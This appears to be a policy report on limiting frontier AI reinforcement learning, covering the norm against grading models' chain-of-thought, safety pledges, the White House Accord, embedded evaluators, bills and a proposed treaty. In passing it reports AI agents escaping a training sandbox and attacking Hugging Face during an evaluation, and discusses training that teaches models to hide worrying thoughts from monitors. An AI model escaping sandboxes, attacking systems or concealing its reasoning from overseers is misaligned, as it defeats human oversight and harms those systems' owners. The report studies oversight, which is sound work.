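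OpenAI has most openly adopted the norm against training against a model's reasoning. It published tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and later added results to the system cards of several older models and released much of the test suite so that rivals could report their own scores. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning away from automated graders. Anthropic reports its own lapses as errors, which suggests that it accepts the norm too. As of late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly whether they trained against the reasoning.

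Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken the norm by accident:

| Model | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Training exposed the reasoning to oversight, apparently because priorities were unclear | A risk report by Anthropic, clarified with METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An error exposed under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another error exposed about 8% of training episodes | A risk update by Anthropic |
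| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of rollouts | OpenAI's automated scan of past runs |

The Anthropic cases come from Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which argues that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in a rollout and checks whether the score changes. It guesses that building a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks.

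Outsiders discovered none of these breaches. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research even congratulated OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's scan later showed that it hadn't entirely done so, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. If specialists with contacts inside the company couldn't tell, customers couldn't either. Laboratories that never look for breaches also appear better in the record. Every case in the table comes from disclosures by two companies, and the others may have reported nothing either because their training was clean or because they never scanned it.

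OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood before publishing them and added information that Redwood had asked for. OpenAI concluded that the grading probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra worry about deploying them. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning ambitions for power or other worrying thoughts. If such thoughts appeared in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and the grader marked them down, it would penalize only 15 rollouts in a million. OpenAI's tests could have missed an effect that small, yet it might be enough to change the model in a very large run. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing how much RL OpenAI had done, which the company treats as a commercial secret.

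A dispute in September 2026 showed how narrow the norm is. The Information reported that OpenAI was using a technique that made its models reveal less of their thinking, and Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, accused the company of approaching a safety "redline". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that OpenAI's Astra, released that week, seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't confirmed reducing the model's visible reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 warning, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Even if the reports were right, the norm covers what graders may score, so a model that needs less written reasoning doesn't break it.

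Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, suggested that the problem is general. Better pretraining and some architectural changes help a model reason without writing anything down. RL and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow. A laboratory could therefore follow the norm fully and still lose most of the monitorability it was meant to protect.

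A norm against scoring a model's reasoning in training may also forbid something useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their eventual output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. Earlier training had made the three models' reasoning less revealing, and the new reward made all three easier to monitor. If the result holds for frontier models, a flat ban on scoring the reasoning would be a mistake. A better norm would return to the 2025 paper's original request by letting developers score the reasoning only after showing that monitors still catch misconduct, and by requiring them to publish the test results in the system card.

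The norm has spread partly because it doesn't limit how much RL a laboratory can do. Its spread is therefore weak evidence of whether laboratories would accept a norm that limits the amount.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

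A copy of the list from launch day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 are anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

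| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Meta also supplied many signatories, while xAI was absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the letter played down the danger. He argued that readers could take a phrase like "address emerging risks" to mean either fixing leaky sandboxes or preventing human extinction. thezvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, since it let people with very different fears sign the same text. That is a good defence of the letter as a way to get the government's attention, but the letter is weak as a norm because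 it contains no commitment that anyone could breach. Amodei could have doubled Anthropic's RL the next day without contradicting it. The employees didn't promise to refuse any work either, unlike those who would sign the conditional pledge, described earlier, to leave capability research.

The letter probably matters more as evidence of what people in the field believe. An engineer with doubts about a training run now knows that hundreds of colleagues share some of them, which makes it easier to object. The anonymous signatures help less, because nobody can hold an unknown person to an opinion.

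In September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's call for pacing. Their endorsements went further than the letter because they came from the people who set the budgets, but none of the three specified a pace. The subscribers in *Buist* still cited the endorsements as evidence of an illegal agreement. The easiest promise to check was to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI said it would match. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see and publish.

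### Resignations and whistleblowers

Employees can see breaches that outsiders can't, so a norm on RL depends on whether they object, resign or tell someone outside.

Resignations put the most pressure on a laboratory when many people threaten to leave together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. A similar threat could stop a reckless training run, though these employees used theirs to restore a chief executive whom the board had said it couldn't trust. Many of them also owned equity whose value depended on the outcome. Employees whose savings are in the company's shares lose money when it slows down, which makes them less likely to threaten to quit over a reckless run.

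A single resignation mostly affects a company's reputation. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. A norm should work this way, with the offender losing a valued researcher to a rival. But OpenAI also lost someone who might have objected to its next risky decision.

Departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity under the company's exit papers if they refused to promise never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms only after journalists exposed them in May 2024. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could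 hold the companies to account, and that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them. According to The Hill, they asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support open debate.

California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to their managers or the authorities. An engineer who learned that a laboratory was secretly grading its model's reasoning would probably struggle to show that this posed a catastrophic danger. Protection also varies by company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. A norm that depends on staff speaking up will therefore constrain the more open laboratories most and give the others an advantage.

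### How safety pledges give way

Twenty companies have agreed since 2024 to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and 12 had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the 12 policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development, but those of xAI and Amazon did not.

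Two months after that count, Anthropic weakened the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, no longer requires a pause if Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, called the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the reasons but feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

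Anthropic reasons as A does in the payoff table, where A ends up with −2 if it restrains itself while B races. This reasoning is partly sound, but it means the pledge places almost no constraint on Anthropic in a close race. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. Yet in November the company postponed its next pretraining run when it had no apparent lead of that kind. Written commitments seem to be a poor guide to behaviour, since companies may do more or less than they pledge.

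Other developers had included escape clauses from the start. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says that its adoption of its own rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

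These clauses make a pledge easier to give, because no company has to fear being the only one bound. They also let standards fall in steps. Suppose every laboratory checks 150 environments before a run, and one cuts its sample to 20. If the clause required the others only to stay stricter than that rival, they could cut their samples to 21. If 2% of the environments had a loophole, the chance that a sample would include none of those environments would rise from 5% to 65% (0.98²¹). OpenAI's other conditions should prevent a fall that steep, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In the draft contract, an independent auditor decides when an outsider's progress justifies a higher limit, and each increase is small.

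Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports its panel's view that such frameworks have "weak teeth". The panel also found that leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave reassurances that didn't match their commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

SB 53 gives pledges some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A promise about RL in such a framework would be legally binding until the developer changed it, and an employee who reported a breach would have better protection. However, developers choose what to include and can revise their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match its legal duties and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Whether a promise is enforceable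 may therefore depend on which document contains it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Scientists have held to a voluntary pause before. By 1974, biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared they would create a new disease. In July that year, 11 researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Berg later recalled that the pause held everywhere, although many scientists disliked it.

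Scientists' voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they and their universities could be sued over infections, and some accounts credit this warning with winning over doubters. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, made the recommendations conditions of its grants.

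The pause held for several reasons. The letter named particular experiments, so everyone knew what counted as a breach. Relatively few laboratories had the skills to do them, and the scientists asking for restraint were leaders in the field. The conference gave the pause a foreseeable end. Most importantly, biologists gained credit by publishing, so anyone seeking credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it.

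Frontier RL meets some of these conditions. Only a few companies do it at the largest scale, their researchers know one another, and the norm on grading reasoning shows that they can agree on a narrow rule. But a laboratory can earn money from a model without explaining how it was trained, so it can profit from a breach and keep it secret. No single funder can cut off a laboratory's money. The commercial stakes in 1974 were also small by comparison, though they did exist. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

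Compliance declined once a race began. In 1977, San Francisco researchers competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA, and the public learned of the incident months later from a report in *Science*. The incident resembles the accidental grading of reasoning, except that repeating a frontier training run costs far more than repeating a cloning experiment.

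Laboratories could do part of what the journals did. The organisations that run the leading benchmarks could list only models whose developers had published a record of what their graders could see. A laboratory that broke the norm would then have to falsify this record to get credit for its result, and an employee who knew the record was false would have something specific to report.

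## Holding every laboratory to one rule: audits, statutes and treaties

A laboratory can revise its own pledges, and outsiders may never learn that it has broken a norm. A rule for every laboratory needs an inspector and someone with the power to stop a training run. By early December 2026, six American companies had signed a voluntary accord, and California and the European Union had laws requiring developers to assess or disclose risks. Proposals to limit how fast laboratories develop models still existed only as essays, drafts and bills.

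### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The one-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they behave as intended), especially in cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
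2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problem it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both.

The Accord's monitoring applies "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It therefore covers RL runs, which several of the bills in Congress don't clearly cover. But the Accord doesn't limit compute or speed. A laboratory could do ten times as much RL and still comply with every term, so the Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

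The accord has no penalties either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, although Microsoft is now free to train its own large models.

The auditor also has a narrow job, which is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. A control that consists of one person reading alerts every morning would meet this standard as long as that person does so.

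On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, but it will be much harder to tell whether the standards are strict, particularly if each company writes its own.

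### What an auditor would have to see

An auditor who had to check a limit on RL would need more than the Accord promises. The evidence depends on the kind of limit:

| Limit | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| RL compute | Logs of weight updates, rollouts and graders, and a way to convert them into FLOP |
| Task difficulty | Pass rates for each task at each update, with cheating removed |
| Length and tools | Full records of rollouts and of every outside connection |
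| Environment quality | The scoring code, and a sample of rollouts that the auditor has chosen |
| A pause | The planned start date, the cluster's logs and the safety case for restarting |

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has published the clearest terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

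Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Each exclusion is understandable, but each would make an RL limit harder to check. To calculate compute from tokens, an auditor has to know how many parameters the model uses per token, which is part of the architecture. Without that number, the auditor would have to work from chip-hours and either measure the speed the chips achieved or trust the developer's figure. An auditor also can't tell whether a developer is training on customer sessions without seeing something of those sessions, although token counts might be enough for the billing comparison. If the company's lawyers took part in a decision to pause or restart a run, some messages explaining it may be privileged.

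These gaps matter less if the auditor only has to certify that a run stayed within its limit. Anthropic regards compute and training details as commercially sensitive, but METR could confirm a total without publishing it.

A shortage of evaluators may be a bigger problem. Suppose the rule requires 16 inspections of the example run, each covering 150 environments, and an environment takes an hour to read. The inspections would then take 2,400 hours. Six people working 40 hours a week have about 2,570 hours in the 75 days of the run, so a single run would take up nearly all of their time.

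METR has the deepest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. The writer thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are doing something useful but haven't delivered the employee-like access they promised.

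The other difficulty is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially, but it still chooses them. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy, and Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to AI developers. A common fund and an auditor appointed by someone else would be better, regardless of how good the evaluators chosen so far are.

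None of these evaluators can stop a run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors belong to an authority that can punish the bank. Even that power may not be enough. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and hadn't pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

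### What Amodei has asked governments to do

Dario Amodei's proposals became much stricter between June and November 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer enough, and that frontier models should be tested and audited as aircraft are. Qualified third parties would test large models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a model's deployment, but decisions about training would still be left to the developer.

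His September essay gave two reasons for going further. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face attack had also shown him what a misaligned swarm of agents could do, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.
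- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because models then couldn't scheme or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

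In the November essay announcing Anthropic's delay to pretraining, Amodei turns this into five principles for a federal law. The first three are risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. A developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block internal training and deployment too, through a defined administrative process.

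His fourth principle would limit the speed of self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more powerful model, a developer could not use it to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a shorter version of this restriction.

A worked example shows what such a wait would do. Suppose the next model takes 120 days of research with the old model's help, and the new model makes research either twice or ten times as fast. During the wait, the laboratory carries on with the old one. The time to the next model is then:

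| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 93 days |

With a 90-day wait and a tenfold speed-up, for example, the old model completes three quarters of the work in 90 days and the new model does the rest in three days. The wait matters most when self-improvement is fastest, because it stops one generation from following another within weeks. This is what Amodei means when he compares the wait to a reactor's control rod. A two-week wait would do little if self-improvement were slower.

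The wait is a weak limit on RL, though. The developer could keep training its existing model with RL during the wait. It could also divide one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly more powerful" than the last, unless the law compared each with the model in use when the previous wait ended. A long RL run also produces a series of saved copies, each slightly better than the one before, so the law would have to specify which copy starts the wait.

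The fifth principle comes closer to a limit on training. UA.News describes two versions. One would cap the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. The other would forbid them to train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would let an agency set the thresholds. Its advantage is that it restrains developers only where their safeguards are too weak. But the cap is closer to the common rule that removed most of the danger in Gan's model, and inspectors can measure compute more easily than they can judge whether safeguards are adequate.

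thezvi supports the principles but doubts that they would have "teeth". A company determined to satisfy the letter of a risk-assessment law could probably write a report that did so while telling the regulator little. In thezvi's view Anthropic has already shown how this might happen, by keeping one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

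On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to keep building smarter AI but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

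The statement's other principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To set these, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_n, its perplexity is

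exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_n) / n).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its progress on it even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

Perplexity would be a poor way to limit RL, because RL can raise a model's pass rate on difficult tasks without improving its predictions of text. A laboratory could therefore multiply its RL without crossing the threshold. A threshold would still limit the models that laboratories start from, and models that predict text well before RL tend to score better after it. Comparing companies would also be difficult. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

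OpenAI's proposed condition for passing the first threshold is more useful here because it would focus on monitorability. Heavy RL can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning, so a developer that had to prove monitorability might have to change how it trains.

OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. But OpenAI doesn't explain in its statement who would enforce them or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei asks Congress to handle enforcement.

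### The bills in Congress

Anthropic's draft bill is milder than its chief executive's November essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models only if they had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the bill, such developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

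Stopping a model would be difficult. The government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term danger that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused harm on that scale. During OpenAI's September run, an agent in training clearly escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot, but the incident would not have come close to the threshold.

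The Senate draft would shift the burden of going to court from the government to the developer, which would have to sue to overturn a government decision to block the release of a model judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and no text was public by mid-September.

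The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The most specific is a new version of the FRONTIER Act, described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills.

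Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar objects that slowing down, as Amodei proposes, isn't enough.

| Proposal | Does it reach training? | Does it limit speed? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, through monitoring | No | Only the company |
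| Anthropic's draft bill | Possibly, if a judge halts a model's use inside the company | No | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate draft | Not clearly, since the power to block covers release | No | The government, subject to appeal |
| Rewritten FRONTIER Act | Partly, through audits of AI-led development | No | Not yet clear |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes | Yes, by a waiting period and thresholds | A government agency |
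| OpenAI's statement | Yes, if training would pass a threshold | Only at the thresholds | OpenAI hasn't said |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Yes, for superintelligent AI | It sets a permanent ceiling | The ban would apply by law |

The proposals closest to becoming law mostly require tests, and proposals that limit speed have no legislative text. A test before release gives a laboratory some reason to train carefully, because a model that fails earns nothing. But it would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which agents carried out during an evaluation, or the DNS escape, which happened during a training run.

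The proposals also differ on state law. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's bill would override some of them. UA.News reports that after Anthropic's bill leaked in October, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on state law. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply. Trahan's version would override only less strict state laws.

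### State and European rules

The main duties in existing rules apply only to developers whose models exceed a high threshold of compute or capability, and the state duties usually also depend on the developer's size. The rules require disclosure or risk management, and none limits how much RL a developer can use.

| Rule | Main duties | Does it reach training? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
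| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Partly, through the framework and reports on internal use | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | Partly, through the protocols | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency about safety, as Amodei describes it | Probably only through disclosure | No |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, including risks from development | No |

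New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for a frontier laboratory. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

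That makes the AI Act the strongest of the four. It requires providers to reduce risks from development, which could justify demands about graders or sandboxes. But it covers only models that a provider places on the European market. It would not cover a model that a laboratory trained in the United States, used there to build the next one and never sold in Europe.

### An international limit

No American or European law can bind a laboratory in China that sells nothing abroad. The most detailed plan for a worldwide limit is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues argue that a country can't usefully stop alone.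 If only the United States paused, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else overtook them.

The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that enforced two thresholds. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The reinforcement learning in the example run uses 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the upper threshold. Some older and fairly modest systems also exceed it, such as DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

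If the draft agreement limited only new training, people could keep using existing models and developers could add RL to them. It therefore limits post-training as well. It also restricts research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers would get more capability from the same compute every year.

Verification would start with the chips. Governments would trace existing ones through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would follow new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The number is low for a reason. At the speed assumed for the example run, 16 chips perform about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they would need

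10²⁴ / (2×10¹⁵) = 5×10⁸ seconds,

or about 16 years, to reach the ban. They would reach the monitored threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two months.

Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one. RL makes this difficult because generating rollouts looks much like serving customers. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first and developing tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. Inspectors would probably need the developers' logs as well.

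They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's technological lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist, and propose a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

The heads of the laboratories have suggested something looser. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) reports that Altman called for a global body at a summit in India in early 2026 and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that he and Pachocki later wanted such a body to be able to slow frontier development if necessary. Such an agency could adjust to new evidence more easily than a treaty with fixed thresholds,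 but it could slow a laboratory only if the governments of the leading countries had first agreed to obey it.

China would want something in return for accepting inspections and a limit that bound both countries, and the United States could offer to relax its export controls on chips. Chinese laboratories have less computing power than their American rivals, so the offer would be valuable, and chips sold under such a deal would be easy to trace. But a delivered chip can't be taken back. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had shipped by then. If those chips were about as fast as the ones in the example run and worked together, they could finish that run in less than two days. A careful deal would deliver chips in instalments, each after a successful inspection, so that a breach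 ended the supply.

Amodei wants talks with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would keep chips out of any bargain. Congress may settle the matter through the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers want to attach new restrictions. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would protect the American lead, but a president who later wanted to relax the ban in exchange for a limit on training would need Congress's approval.

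The two governments have begun to talk, and in September they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement. If an agent being trained in one country attacked a target in the other, the hotline could keep the accident from being mistaken for an act of war, but it would not limit training in either country.

### The case against a common rule

Opponents make a serious argument that the rule could let Chinese laboratories take the lead. Amodei himself says American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the slower case of the worked example, a 90-day wait delays each generation by 45 days. If Chinese developers improved at the same rate and didn't wait, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations. Developers that had not accepted the rule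 would then end up ahead, and everyone would have less say over how those developers trained their models.

The comparison is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese laboratories would also have less to copy if American ones slowed down. According to thezvi, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But his argument depends on the export controls working, and in November the Commerce Department was still closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad.

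Critics also object that the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams would let them "close the club" behind them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Hot Air says the outside evaluators come from a small movement with personal and financial ties to Anthropic.

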